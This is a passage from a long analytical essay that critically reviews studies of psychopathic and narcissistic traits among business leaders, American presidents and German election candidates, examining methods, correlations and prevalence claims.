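Two other comparisons are often cited as evidence about business leaders, but neither measured how many of them are psychopaths. In 2005 Belinda Board and Fritzon compared 39 senior managers and chief executives of British companies with 1,085 current and former patients of Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital in England. The managers scored higher than the patients on histrionic personality, a pattern of theatrical and attention-seeking behaviour, and lower on antisocial traits. They also scored higher on narcissistic and obsessive-compulsive traits, although Brooks notes that those two differences were not statistically significant.

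Board and Fritzon argued that this profile resembles the interpersonal and emotional side of psychopathy. But the managers never took a psychopathy test, and Fradera adds that the scales they did take had not been well validated. It is also not very worrying that the managers were more theatrical than patients in a secure hospital, since managers give presentations as part of their work.

The psychologist Kevin Dutton compared psychopathic traits across professions in his 2012 book *The Wisdom of Psychopaths*. He put the Levenson scale online, asked people their occupations and received 5,400 responses. According to *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, the ten occupations with the highest levels of psychopathic traits in Britain were CEOs, lawyers, people in radio and television, salespeople, surgeons, journalists, priests, police officers, chefs and civil servants.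 The ten lowest were care assistants, nurses, therapists, craftspeople, stylists, charity workers, teachers, creative artists, doctors and accountants.

The list ranks occupations by their level of psychopathic traits but doesn't give the percentage of psychopaths in each, so CEOs could rank first even if almost all of them were harmless. The respondents chose to take part, and nobody checked whether those who said they were CEOs were telling the truth. They could include people who lied, as well as people who truthfully call themselves CEOs but run companies with no employees.

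The ranking would have a top ten even if the occupations didn't differ. If the 5,400 people were spread evenly over 54 such occupations, with 100 people in each, the highest occupation's average would be expected to fall about 0.23 standard deviations above the overall average by chance, and the lowest about as far below it. Real occupations vary in size, and CEOs are rare, so their average probably came from a small group and could easily be further off by chance. Surgeons ranked near the top and doctors near the bottom, which may reflect a real difference between the two jobs or only chance.

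The bottom of the list is harder to attribute to chance, because at least half of those occupations involve looking after people. Such work may attract kind people and put off callous ones. Nurses may also answer questions about whether they care about others in the way they think a nurse should.

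## Whether dark traits lead to leadership

Psychopaths may reach management because their traits help them win promotion or because companies are bad at noticing those traits, and counting them doesn't show which explanation is right. Landay, Harms and Crede (2019), in *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?*, combined results from 92 independent samples to see how psychopathy relates to leadership. They took up the subject after seeing headlines such as "1 in 5 CEOs is a psychopath", according to Iowa State University, where one of the three worked.

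Researchers treat becoming a leader and being good at it as separate outcomes. By the definitions in *Differential Behavioral Pathways Linking Personality to Leadership Emergence and Effectiveness in Groups*, leadership emergence means becoming influential in a group and taking on the leader's role, while leadership effectiveness is how well the person then guides the group towards its goals. Landay and colleagues also looked at transformational leadership, a style in which the leader motivates people with a vision and personal attention. They found these links with psychopathy:

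| Outcome | All samples | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becoming a leader | weak positive | weak positive | almost none |
| Being effective | weak negative | weak positive | negative |
| Transformational leadership | moderate negative | negative | negative |

The researchers think people excuse ruthlessness in men but punish it in women, because ruthless women seem to break the norms both for women and for female leaders. This is plausible, but the correlations can't show whether raters judged the same behaviour differently or psychopathic men and women behaved differently.

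In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Landay and Harms wrote that employees "really, really disliked" leaders with psychopathic tendencies. A moderate correlation hardly justifies that wording, since it leaves about 91% of the variation in ratings unexplained. Employees can also find a manager uninspiring without hating them.

According to Medical News Today, the researchers acknowledged that they had relatively few studies to draw on, that the studies measured psychopathy in different ways, and that most relied on subjective ratings of success. Iowa State University adds that some leaders rated their own effectiveness and may have been generous.

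The link with becoming a leader also depends on what counts as leadership. *Motivation to Lead as Mediator of Relations Between the Dark Triad* notes that psychopathy was related to the number of leadership positions people had held, but not to their peers' ratings of them as informal leaders. People with psychopathic traits may impress those who make appointments more than those who work beside them. Or they may quit or lose jobs more often, and so hold many leadership positions without reaching a high one.

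Landay and Harms conclude that organisations are failing to screen out dangerous men. Even a correlation of zero would support this, because psychopaths would then be as common among leaders as among everyone else. A distinguished career is therefore weak evidence that a person lacks psychopathic traits.

### Boldness and callousness

According to *In Search of the Psychopathic Leader* (Palmen, 2021), Hare's remark about psychopaths in the boardroom reflects a theory that some psychopathic features outwardly resemble the talents companies want in a leader. If so, the features that help people become leaders may not be the ones that make psychopaths dangerous.

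The best evidence on whether dark traits lead to leadership comes from *Correlates of psychopathic personality traits in everyday life*, an online survey of 3,388 people. The number of leadership positions people had held correlated at 0.13 with their total psychopathy score and 0.15 with fearless dominance, the boldness part of the questionnaire. The correlation with coldheartedness was only 0.05, equivalent to a quarter of one per cent of the variation in positions held. In *Implications of Psychopathy for the Workplace*, Smith (2013) similarly found that bolder people took part in more leadership activities, while meanness and disinhibition were unrelated to them, in a sample of 312 members of the public.

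Subordinates also see boldness differently from callousness. In *Can Psychopathy Be Adaptive at Work?*, subordinates who rated their managers as bold tended to describe them as serving their staff, while those who rated them as mean or disinhibited tended to describe them as abusive. Because the same subordinates supplied both ratings, a general liking for the boss could explain part of this. *No Regard for Those Who Need It* avoids that problem by having leaders rate their own psychopathy and subordinates rate how selfishly the leaders behaved. The two ratings had a modest correlation of 0.24.

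Callousness may do more harm when a leader has more power. PsyPost's *Teams led by powerful but psychopathic leaders perform worse, study finds* (2023) describes research by Iris Kranefeld on leaders' meanness, meaning low empathy and aggressive manipulation. Subordinates of mean leaders rated their team's performance lower when the leader had a lot of power. These ratings are opinions, not measures of sales or output. Still, they are a reason to think that a callous person who did little harm in a junior post might do more in a senior one.

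### From a correlation to a percentage

Estimating the share of leaders who are psychopaths from a correlation between psychopathy and leadership requires a few assumptions. Suppose that psychopathy scores follow a bell curve, that a study includes equal numbers of leaders and other people, and that the correlation is 0.07, which most psychologists would call weak.

1. With two equal groups and a small correlation, the difference between their averages is about twice the correlation. Here it is 0.14 standard deviations.
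2. Set the cut-off so that 1% of the non-leaders score above it. On a bell curve, that is 2.33 standard deviations above their average.
3. The leaders' average is 0.14 higher, so the same cut-off is only 2.19 standard deviations above it.
4. On a bell curve, about 1.4% of people score above that point.

A weak correlation therefore raises the rate from 1% to 1.4%. We can reverse the calculation to find how far leaders' average score would have to exceed other people's to produce the popular figures. For 4% of leaders to be above the cut-off, their average would have to be 0.58 standard deviations higher. For 21%, it would have to be about 1.5 standard deviations higher. A randomly chosen leader would then score above a randomly chosen non-leader 86% of the time, a difference that anyone who worked in an office would notice.

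Leaders make up less than half the population, and chief executives are much rarer. To allow for this, a second calculation ranks everyone by how far they have risen and assumes that rank and psychopathy both follow bell curves. The cut-off is again set so that 1% of the whole population exceeds it. For comparison, the table includes narcissism and extraversion, using their correlations with leadership emergence from *Narcissism and Leadership* (Grijalva, Harms and colleagues, 2015).

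| Correlation with leadership | Highest-ranking 10% | Highest-ranking 1% | Highest-ranking 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 (the example above) | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| 0.13 (psychopathy and posts held) | 1.7% | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| 0.16 (narcissism) | 1.9% | 2.7% | 3.5% |
| 0.33 (extraversion) | 3.4% | 6.4% | 10.0% |

Each percentage is the share of that group above the cut-off for the trait. With the correlation from the online survey, psychopathy would be less than three times as common among the highest-ranking 0.1% of people as in the population. The correlation would have to be 0.23 for the rate among the top 1% to reach 4%, and 0.63 for it to reach 21%. At 0.63, psychopathy would predict leadership almost twice as strongly as extraversion does, even though extraversion makes people look like leaders almost by definition.

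On these assumptions, the claim that one in five chief executives is a psychopath is very hard to defend. The supply-chain survey reached 21% only by using a lenient cut-off. The 3.9% that Babiak found among managers is also above the calculated rate, but by much less, and the unusual sample or the single rater could explain the difference.

The bell curve may also be the wrong model. Checklist scores have a long upper tail, and a small group of very high scorers can have little effect on a correlation. Suppose that 1% of the public and 4% of managers are psychopaths, that psychopaths score three standard deviations above other people, and that everyone else in the two groups is alike. The extra 3 percentage points raise the managers' average by only 0.09 standard deviations. In a study with equal numbers from each group, the correlation would be about 0.04, and researchers would need almost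 5,000 people to have a good chance of detecting it. If 21% of managers were psychopaths, the correlation would be about 0.22, which an ordinary study could detect easily.

Landay and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence against a rate of one in five but very little against a rate of one in 25. In Babiak's sample, the managers' average score was no higher than the public's, despite the extra high scorers.

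Other departures from the model could lower the rate. Landay and colleagues found small but consistent curves in the relationship between psychopathy and each leadership outcome. Landay and Harms suggest that leaders may be most effective at a moderate level of psychopathy, with enough boldness to make hard decisions but not enough recklessness and nastiness to frighten people. If the same is true of promotion, moderately psychopathic people are the most likely to be promoted, and a calculation that assumes a straight line overestimates how many extreme scorers reach the top.

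The effect of dark traits on promotion is hardest to judge for very senior posts, because chief executives rarely take psychopathy tests and estimates for them are extrapolated from people with less power. A board choosing someone to close factories may value a coldness that would count against a team leader. But a chief executive has usually been through many promotions, and each one gave former colleagues a chance to warn the people deciding.

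### Narcissists and first impressions

The evidence is stronger for narcissism, at least for getting noticed as a leader. Grijalva and colleagues combined 18 samples with 3,131 people and found a correlation of 0.16 between narcissism and leadership emergence after correcting for measurement error (0.12 uncorrected). With a correlation of 0.16 in the bell-curve calculation, the most narcissistic 1% of the population would make up 2.7% of the highest-ranking 1%.

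But emergence in these studies mostly meant looking like a leader, not holding a senior job. Twelve of the 18 samples were undergraduates. In a typical study, a few strangers discuss a problem with nobody in charge, then say who led. The correlation was 0.18 when raters had known the person for less than a week and 0.09 when they had known the person longer, but the confidence intervals overlapped.

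In a 1998 experiment by Paulhus, described by Grijalva and colleagues, groups met for discussions over several weeks. After the first meeting, members described the narcissists in their group as confident and entertaining, but by the end they described them as hostile, arrogant and cold. A short interview would therefore be a bad way to pick anyone for power, because it may end while narcissists are still making a good impression.

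Most of the early advantage seems to come from extraversion. Narcissism correlated with extraversion at 0.55, and extraversion with emergence as a leader at 0.33. If narcissists became leaders only because they are outgoing, we would expect a correlation between narcissism and emergence of 0.55 × 0.33, or 0.18. The observed figure was 0.16, so narcissism adds nothing once extraversion is taken into account. *Leader emergence*, a set of three studies of four-person groups, found however that the power dimension of narcissism predicted who reported emerging as a leader, even after allowing for extraversion and the other Big Five traits. Both results may be right, since a craving for authority could help a person take charge while the vanity and self-admiration in a total score add nothing. In the third *Leader emergence* study, experts also picked out narcissistic executives as leaders, so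 the effect isn't confined to students.

Narcissists were no better at leading. Across 32 samples and 5,593 people, the correlation between narcissism and effectiveness was 0.03. The result depended on who gave the rating:

| Who rated the leader's effectiveness | Correlation with narcissism |
|---|---|
| The leader | 0.29 |
| Subordinates | 0.12 |
| Supervisors | 0.04 |
| Peers | 0.02 |

The gap between 0.29 and the other figures is what one would expect if narcissists overrate their own work. Because of this gap, asking candidates about their record will favour the narcissists. Grijalva and colleagues found signs of a curve here as well, with moderately narcissistic leaders rated best, so there are some poor leaders at both extremes of narcissism even though the average is almost zero.

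Less research has examined whether Machiavellian people are more likely to become leaders, and it shows no clear advantage for them. In *Predicting Leader Emergence with Bright and Dark Traits*, leaders scored lower on the Mach-IV than other people. When the researchers considered all nine traits in the study together, only extraversion, openness and dominance predicted who became a leader.

### Judging chief executives from a distance

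Few chief executives will fill in a narcissism questionnaire, so management scholars look for outward signs. In the best-known attempt, a 2007 study of the American computer industry, Arijit Chatterjee and Donald Hambrick combined several signs into one index, including the size of the chief executive's photograph in the annual report, how often he said "I" and "me" in interviews, and how far his pay exceeded that of the second-highest-paid executive. Companies whose chief executives scored high made more and bigger acquisitions and had more extreme results, but on average they performed no better or worse than others. Later researchers added the size of the chief executive's signature.

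These signs are appealing because they come from public documents and a chief executive can't fake them for a psychologist. But each could easily have some other cause.

Pronouns have the weakest support. In 2015 Angela Carey and colleagues pooled data from more than 4,800 people who had taken narcissism tests and provided samples of their speech or writing, and found a correlation close to zero between narcissism and saying "I". Signature size has some support. Charles Ham and colleagues reported in 2017 that people with larger signatures tended to score higher on narcissism in an experiment, but the size of a signature also depends on habit and the space available.

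The size of a photograph may reflect a designer's taste or a company's tradition. Pay gaps are even harder to interpret. Suppose a chief executive earns $6 million and his deputy earns $2 million, a ratio of three. If the deputy retires and the company has to pay $4 million to attract a replacement, the ratio falls to 1.5. By this measure the chief executive would be much less narcissistic, even though only the deputy's pay has changed.

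Combining several signs of narcissism helps if their errors are unrelated, because the errors then tend to cancel out. The errors in these signs may be related, because a founder who dominates his board can probably get a large photograph, frequent mentions in press releases and very high pay whether or not he is vain. An index built from these signs may therefore measure power over a company at least as well as it measures narcissism.

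Grijalva and colleagues expected such measures to exaggerate narcissism's effects, since the same researchers often devise the measures of both narcissism and success. They tested this with six samples that used public records or students' ratings of chief executives based on short biographies. The correlation with effectiveness was zero, about the same as with questionnaires, so they found no evidence of exaggeration. This doesn't validate the measures, because a measure unrelated to narcissism would also give a correlation of zero.

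Even if these measures do pick out narcissists, they cannot show how common narcissism is among chief executives, because they only rank chief executives against each other. Most people have no photograph in an annual report, so the measures cannot be used to compare chief executives with the public or to say how many of them are above a cut-off based on the general population.

### Wanting power and getting it

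Two recent reviews examine the dark triad at work, and neither settles how people reach the top. *Relationship Between Leadership, Personality, and the Dark Triad in Workplace* (Bueno-de la Fuente, Núñez-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) covers 15 studies of 16,621 people. Narcissism was associated with holding leadership posts and earning higher salaries, but leaders high in any of the three traits tended to perform worse, especially in junior roles. One study supplied 6,957 of the people, or 42%.

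All 15 studies measured personality and career at the same time, so they can't show which came first. Reverse causation is a serious possibility for narcissism. Mahadevan and Jordan describe a theory in which narcissism rises when people gain social status and falls when they lose it. If the theory is right, some narcissistic executives were fairly modest before their promotion. A personality test given before someone receives great power would then underestimate how narcissistic they will be afterwards.

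Hafeez and Qadeer (2026), in *When and Which Dark Traits Shine?*, reviewed 107 studies with 51,124 respondents and concluded that the dark triad can be useful in the right conditions. They used search terms such as "benefits of Dark Triad", included only studies that had assessed a positive outcome, and at the last stage discarded 18 articles that reported no positive outcomes. Their review is a fair catalogue of the benefits researchers have reported, but it can't show how often those benefits occur or whether they outweigh the harm. They also repeat Babiak's comparison of 5.9% of managers with 1.2% of the public as if it were a general finding about companies. Pina e Cunha, Clegg and colleagues, in *Drawing on the Dark Triad to Teach Effective Leadership Is Dangerous*, object to presenting these traits as good for leaders, which they consider bad theory and bad for management.

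To explain why people high in dark traits do or don't reach high positions, researchers need to separate wanting power from getting it. These people do seem to want status. In two online studies with 591 people, Mahadevan and Jordan found that they generally wanted respect and admiration, said they behaved assertively, and believed they had already gained high status. They cared much less about being liked, once the researchers accounted for the overlap between wanting status and wanting to be liked. This held mainly for the bold and antagonistic parts of the traits and not for impulsiveness or planning. But the narcissists' ratings of their own leadership suggest that people can believe they have status without having it.

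A smaller study of 96 people, *Leader emergence and affective empathy*, measured who emerged as a leader. Those who wanted power for their own benefit were more likely to emerge as leaders (a correlation of 0.25), and those high in psychopathy were less likely (−0.25). The two traits were almost unrelated. Because the sample was small, the true correlation for psychopathy could be anywhere from about −0.43 to −0.05, but the result is a reason not to treat ambition and psychopathy as the same thing.

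The best test is to measure personality first and see who gains power later. Cameron Anderson and colleagues did this in two studies published in 2020. They measured how disagreeable (selfish, aggressive and manipulative) people were before their careers began, then measured their power at work about 14 years later. Disagreeable people had no advantage, while extraverts did. Disagreeable people behaved more dominantly, which helped them, but they were also less generous and cooperative, which held them back about as much. Disagreeableness is close to the antagonism that some psychologists regard as the core of the dark traits, but it isn't the same as psychopathy. The participants also went into ordinary careers, where colleagues have many chances to block someone they dislike.

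Selfish people could be over-represented among leaders even if selectors gave them no advantage. If psychopaths make up 1% of the people qualified for a post and are twice as likely as others to apply, they will make up about 2% of applicants, and about 2% of those appointed if selectors ignore the trait. The effect should be strongest where people have to put themselves forward, as they do for political office.

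## American presidents rated by their biographers

Most American presidents died before psychologists had a test for psychopathy, so researchers have to rely on people who have studied their lives to score them. Around 2000, the psychologists Steven Rubenzer and Thomas Faschingbauer had 121 biographers, journalists and scholars describe the presidents they knew best. Two later studies used these answers to rate the 42 men who held the office from George Washington to George W. Bush. *Fearless Dominance and the U.S. Presidency* (Lilienfeld, Waldman and colleagues, 2012) estimated their psychopathic traits, and *The Double-Edged Sword of Grandiose Narcissism* (Watts, Smith and colleagues, 2013) estimated their narcissism. Because both studies used the same answers, neither is an independent check on the other.

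### From a biographer's answers to a trait score

The experts filled in a long questionnaire that included the NEO PI-R, a 240-item test of the Big Five and 30 narrower traits, in a version written for raters who know the person well. They did not rate psychopathy or narcissism directly. They had to describe each president as he was in the five years before he took office, to limit the influence of what he did as president.

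The biographers gave 177 ratings, about four per president. Washington, Jefferson and Franklin Roosevelt each had at least ten raters, while six presidents had only one. Rubenzer and Faschingbauer rated George W. Bush themselves, using published biographies.

Lilienfeld and colleagues turned these answers into psychopathy scores using formulas from an earlier study of 293 students and prisoners. The formulas assign weights to the 30 narrower traits to predict a person's score on the PPI, Lilienfeld's own psychopathy questionnaire, and accounted for 68% to 79% of the variation in those scores. One formula estimates fearless dominance, or boldness, and the other estimates impulsive antisociality, the selfish and reckless side of psychopathy, which the revised questionnaire calls self-centred impulsivity. Lilienfeld and colleagues also estimated scores on the two broad halves of Hare's checklist,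 one interpersonal and emotional, the other impulsive and antisocial.

Watts and colleagues scored grandiose narcissism more simply, by adding up with equal weight the narrower traits that had correlated with it at 0.3 or more in earlier research. Assertiveness raised a president's score and modesty lowered it. They scored vulnerable narcissism the same way, and also measured how closely each president resembled experts' description of a typical person with narcissistic personality disorder (NPD).

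| Trait | Agreement between pairs of raters (correlation) | Presidents' average above the public's (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Boldness | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Impulsive antisociality | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Hare's checklist: interpersonal and emotional half | 0.31 | 0.74 |
| Hare's checklist: impulsive and antisocial half | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| Grandiose narcissism | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Vulnerable narcissism | 0.33 | 0.01 |
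| NPD traits | 0.53 | 1.05 |

This level of agreement is normal when people rate someone else's personality, and averaging several ratings gives a more reliable score. By the standard formula, the average of four raters has a reliability of 0.84 for boldness and 0.64 for the interpersonal and emotional half of the checklist, compared with 0.56 and 0.31 for presidents with only one rater.

By these estimates, presidents were bolder and much more grandiose than the public, but hardly more impulsive. The 0.74 result received less attention than the boldness result, although it is larger and matters more for choosing a template. Lilienfeld and colleagues group this half of the checklist with boldness as the beneficial, or at least less harmful, side of psychopathy. That is generous, since this half covers guiltlessness and glib charm. In their own results, presidents who scored higher on this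 half faced more impeachment resolutions and had worse records of behaviour such as bullying, cheating and abusing their position.

The size of the gap is uncertain, though. Raters agreed least about this trait, and part of the score comes from being calm, which harms nobody. The comparison may also be unfair if relatives, friends and acquaintances rated the comparison group, as the test's publishers intended for this version, since they were probably kinder than biographers who had read their subjects' letters.

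### Who scored highest, and how they did in office

Both studies ranked the presidents against each other, so a score of zero in the next table means an average president, not an average American.

| President | Boldness (rank) | Grandiose narcissism (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Theodore Roosevelt | 1.46 (1) | 1.64 (2) |
| John F. Kennedy | 1.41 (2) | 0.89 (5) |
| Franklin D. Roosevelt | 1.08 (3) | 0.95 (4) |
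| Ronald Reagan | 0.91 (4) | 0.09 (15) |
| Rutherford B. Hayes | 0.82 (5) | −1.00 (35) |
| Andrew Jackson | 0.52 (9) | 1.31 (3) |
| Lyndon B. Johnson | 0.17 (15) | 1.65 (1) |
| Richard Nixon | −0.54 (28) | 0.86 (6) |
| William Howard Taft | −1.58 (42) | −1.11 (37) |

Small differences between the presidents' scores are not meaningful. Lyndon Johnson scores higher than Theodore Roosevelt on narcissism by only about a hundredth of a standard deviation. Most experts rated only one president, so they had no common standard, and Zachary Taylor's sixth place on boldness is based on one person's ratings.

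The researchers then compared the scores with polls in which historians had rated the presidents' performance, and with events in the historical record:

| Outcome | Boldness | Impulsive antisociality | Grandiose narcissism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall standing in 12 combined surveys | better | no link | better |
| Relations with Congress | better | no link | no link |
| Re-election | no link | no link | no link |
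| Impeachment resolutions | no link | more | more |
| Unethical behaviour, as rated by the experts | no link | more | more |
| Illegal conduct by the president or senior officials | not reported | not reported | no link |

The reported links with success were small. In a 2009 poll by the American broadcaster C-SPAN, boldness explained 3.6% of the variation in overall performance and 6.4% in public persuasiveness. Lilienfeld and colleagues calculated these percentages by dividing a test statistic by 177, the number of ratings. But each of the 42 presidents has only one place in a poll, so it is arguably better to divide by 42, which would give 15% for overall performance. The true link may therefore be stronger than reported, but 42 cases are too few to estimate it precisely.

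Bolder presidents also tended to score higher on an index of greatness built from facts such as years in office, years at war, scandals and assassination. The index is doubtful evidence that a president governed well, because being assassinated raises his score. According to the psychologist Dean Simonton, who devised the index, assassination improves a president's reputation about as much as five years in office.

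The evidence on misconduct is mixed. The same experts described each president's personality and rated his ethics, so an expert's dislike of his subject could alone have produced the link between the two. The scandal measure came from the record and had no connection with narcissism. Impeachment resolutions are also on record, but only a few presidents have come close to removal. Lilienfeld and colleagues repeated their test with three, named as Jackson, Nixon and Clinton. The House of Representatives impeached Andrew Johnson, not Andrew Jackson. If this is only a slip in the text, it doesn't affect the result, but if they entered Jackson in the data, one of their three cases is wrong.

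Watts and colleagues also tried to find out which parts of grandiose narcissism explained its links with success and misconduct. When they controlled for extraversion, nearly all the links with success disappeared. Controlling for agreeableness instead removed the links with misconduct and impeachment. An outgoing, considerate president would have had the useful part of narcissism without the harmful part, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to copy someone capable who isn't a narcissist.

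They also found that grandiose narcissism rose from Washington to Bush. The rise was no longer significant after they controlled for extraversion, so it may reflect a growing need to perform in public. Or experts may notice vanity more easily in men they have watched on television.

### Hindsight, and a sample of 42 winners

Every rater knew how the presidency had turned out. A biographer who has written about Franklin Roosevelt in the Depression and the war will find it hard to describe the Roosevelt of 1930 as timid, regardless of the instructions. Experts who rate living candidates before an election avoid this problem, but their ratings have other problems.

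Lilienfeld and colleagues reply that the experts were answering questions about ordinary personality and didn't know that anyone would calculate boldness from their answers. They add that boldness predicted things with no obvious connection to it, such as good relations with Congress, and that most of the links held after they controlled for intelligence, need for power and other traits. Eight of the 62 historians in the C-SPAN poll had also rated personalities, but leaving them out changed little. Two British polls, with no raters in common, gave broadly similar results. Leaving out the six presidents with a single rater made the links slightly stronger.

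These checks deal well with overlapping raters but less well with hindsight. An expert who has never heard of fearless dominance can still remember a successful president as assertive, cheerful and calm, which are the traits that make up the score. British historians have read much the same history as American ones, so they may share this bias. Watts and colleagues argue that simple bias can't explain why narcissism was associated with both success and disgrace, but experts may infer a large ego from any dramatic presidency, good or bad.

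The sample also contains no losing candidates, so the studies can't show whether boldness or narcissism helps people win the presidency, only how the traits relate to performance among presidents. They also can't show much about extremes. Lilienfeld and colleagues looked for a point beyond which more boldness did harm and didn't find one, but they acknowledge that there may have been too few extremely bold presidents to detect it.

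Formulas developed on living students and prisoners may also fit 18th-century landowners badly. Lilienfeld and colleagues did compare their boldness scores with other judges' ratings of the presidents, and found correlations of 0.54 with charisma and 0.48 with forcefulness. These correlations are decent evidence that the boldness scores measure something real, but they don't support the scores for callousness or dishonesty. Lilienfeld and colleagues also acknowledge the criticism that the Big Five covers honesty and morality poorly, and those qualities would matter most in someone about to receive great power.

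### Does boldness belong to psychopathy?

Journalists reported the 2012 study as a finding about psychopaths. Popular Science's *Fearless Dominance* (2012) raised the question of which president was the most psychopathic before switching to the word "fearless", and the headline of Time's *Psychopathic Traits* (2012) presented such traits as something successful presidents had in common. Lilienfeld and colleagues had written that boldness alone does not make a president psychopathic. Theodore Roosevelt was rated the boldest president but was only slightly above the presidential average on impulsive antisociality.

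Some psychologists would go further and remove boldness from the definition. *An Examination of the Psychopathic Personality Inventory's Nomological Network* (Miller and Lynam, 2011) combined 61 samples of people who had taken Lilienfeld's questionnaire or a close substitute. The impulsive half of the questionnaire correlated at 0.51 with other psychopathy tests and 0.36 with antisocial behaviour, compared with 0.16 and 0.12 for boldness. Boldness correlated much more strongly with extraversion (0.50) and neuroticism (−0.50), so a high scorer is mostly someone outgoing and hard to upset. Miller and Lynam concluded that boldness is a poor measure of psychopathy.

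Lilienfeld, Patrick, Benning and colleagues (2012) replied in *The Role of Fearless Dominance in Psychopathy* that Miller and Lynam come close to settling the matter by definition. In their view, if every part of psychopathy has to be harmful, no healthy trait can belong to it. People in a manic state are often confident and energetic, and psychiatrists don't exclude confidence from mania just because it can be healthy. Cleckley's patients also seemed unusually healthy, and he called this appearance a mask.

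Their best evidence comes from prisoners who met Hare's criteria for psychopathy. The calm ones scored 0.88 standard deviations higher on boldness than the anxious, aggressive ones, and 0.73 higher than prisoners who weren't psychopaths. In five other studies, with 1,274 people, boldness correlated at 0.53 with the interpersonal and emotional part of a questionnaire based on Hare's ideas. But Patrick and colleagues accept that boldness amounts to psychopathy only when it comes with meanness or a lack of restraint, and that the two sides disagree partly about what "psychopathy" should mean.

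Later research supports Miller and Lynam's view that boldness by itself does little harm. *An examination of the Triarchic Model of psychopathy's nomological network* (2019), a meta-analysis by Sleep, Weiss and colleagues, including Miller and Lynam, linked boldness mainly to good adjustment and only weakly to antisocial behaviour. Smith found no significant link between boldness and misconduct at work, but meanness and disinhibition both predicted it.

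*Interactive and curvilinear relations between psychopathic traits and externalizing* (Weiss and colleagues, 2019) describes another of the defenders' arguments, that boldness may matter because it hides worse traits, helping a callous or dishonest person win trust and avoid detection. If so, a selection panel has no reason to reject a candidate for being bold, but it should be slower to trust its own good impression of him.

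The claim that presidents are psychopathic depends partly on whether boldness counts as psychopathy. If it does, their boldness makes them somewhat more psychopathic than the public. Either way, presidents score higher than the public on the interpersonal and emotional half of Hare's checklist, by a larger margin than on boldness, and both sides of the dispute regard those features as psychopathic.

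### Why the scores give no prevalence

Neither study reports what share of presidents were psychopaths or narcissists, and the share can't be calculated from the published figures because the scores have no agreed cut-off. Even the gap of 1.05 for NPD traits can't be used to diagnose anyone, because it measures resemblance to a typical case and doesn't account for distress or impairment.

The gaps between presidents and the public can't replace a cut-off either, because the researchers divided them by the spread among presidents, not the spread among the public. Suppose that scores follow bell curves and that we set a line that 1% of the public would score above on the interpersonal and emotional half of the checklist. If the public's scores are as spread out as the presidents', a gap of 0.74 puts 5.6% of presidents above the line, or two or three of the 42. If the public's scores are one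 and a half times as spread out, the same gap puts only 0.3% of presidents above it, so probably none of them.

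## Candidates and elected politicians

The presidential studies covered only winners, as described by other people. Research on candidates also includes people who lost, and in some studies the politicians describe themselves. *A scoping review of research literature exploring the manifestations and correlates* (Smith, Hachen and colleagues, 2025) found 40 English-language studies, published since 2002, of dark traits in real politicians.

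There is less evidence here than 40 studies would normally provide. Half of the studies concern American politicians, and nearly half report findings about Donald Trump. Fifteen use either the biographers' ratings of presidents or a single set of expert ratings of candidates worldwide. Only seven asked politicians about themselves. Five of those come from one German project and largely cover the same state elections. The other two covered 231 local politicians in Britain and 29 Americans who had run for office.

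This scoping review maps the field without pooling results or grading their quality, so it gives no overall estimate. The studies it summarises report average scores and correlations, which don't show what share of politicians would be above a cut-off. Their most consistent finding is that candidates with higher dark scores attack their opponents more, whether experts rated the candidates or the candidates rated themselves. The findings on performance are less clear. In the British study, local politicians who scored high on the Mach-IV said they did more political manoeuvring, but they did not get significantly worse performance appraisals.

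### Six statements for German candidates

The German project gives the best picture of ordinary politicians. For *Who Are the “Dark” Politicians?*, Maier, Dian and Oschatz (2022) contacted all 3,842 candidates in six state elections held in 2021 and 2022, and 43.5% took part. The researchers removed 41 people who had rushed through the online survey, which left 1,632. Most of these candidates were not powerful, since only about one in six had won a seat and 38% had run for small parties with no seats in parliament.

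Candidates rated six statements from 1 (do not agree at all) to 5 (fully agree):

| Statement, paraphrased | Trait |
|---|---|
| I have sometimes accepted a small harm in order to punish someone who deserved it | Spitefulness |
| It is wise to keep information that could be used against people later | Machiavellianism |
| Some facts are best kept from others for the sake of one's good name | Machiavellianism |
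| I demand the respect that is due to me | Narcissism |
| I hope that my competitors are unsuccessful | Narcissism |
| Anyone who crosses me ends up sorry | Psychopathy |

The average was 2.50 (standard deviation 0.70), which is below the midpoint of 3 and which the researchers call moderate. Some of the statements also mean something different to a politician, and a kind person could agree with two of them. Every candidate wants rivals to fail at the election, and a candidate who has seen newspapers go through a colleague's private life may think it sensible to hide a few things.

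Younger, more right-wing and more ideologically extreme candidates scored higher, but the differences were small. The researchers' model, which adjusts for other personality traits, predicts a gap of about half a point between the far left and the far right, 0.3 points between a 20-year-old and an 80-year-old, and less than 0.2 points between a moderate and an extremist. Two candidates three steps apart on the 11-step left-right scale would differ by 0.14 points, a fifth of a standard deviation. Age, sex, ideology, extremism, incumbency and winning a seat together explained about 5% of the variation in scores.

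Candidates who won seats scored slightly lower than those who lost, by 0.13 points. The difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for basic personality traits, and they conclude that dark candidates are no more successful than others. But one of those traits was honesty-humility, which is close to the opposite of the dark factor, so the adjustment removes much of what the scale is supposed to measure. The unadjusted difference is more useful for judging whether members of parliament are darker than losing candidates, and it suggests they are slightly less dark.

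These answers were also less private than those in most personality research. The researchers told candidates that they might link the answers to outside records, which gave ambitious politicians a reason to answer carefully. Sitting members of parliament and candidates of two right-wing parties, the Christian Democrats and Alternative for Germany, were less likely to take part. Some candidates may have passed the survey to their staff, although the invitation asked them not to.

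### Are the candidates darker than students?

Maier and colleagues report that the candidates scored about 0.5 to 0.7 points higher on average than a sample of German students who had answered the dark factor (D) questionnaires. That would be a large gap, 0.7 to 1 times the candidates' standard deviation. Dark scores usually fall with age, and the candidates were 45 on average, so one would expect them to score lower than students.

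But the candidates and the students answered different questions. According to the study's supplement, *Additional information on the development and the psychometric characteristics*, the researchers took their statements from several questionnaires, including the Short Dark Triad, the Dirty Dozen and the dark factor scales. They left out statements that were too harsh to put to politicians, such as one about lying or cheating to get one's way and one about molesting people for pleasure. Almost everyone rejects such statements, so leaving them out raises the scale's average.

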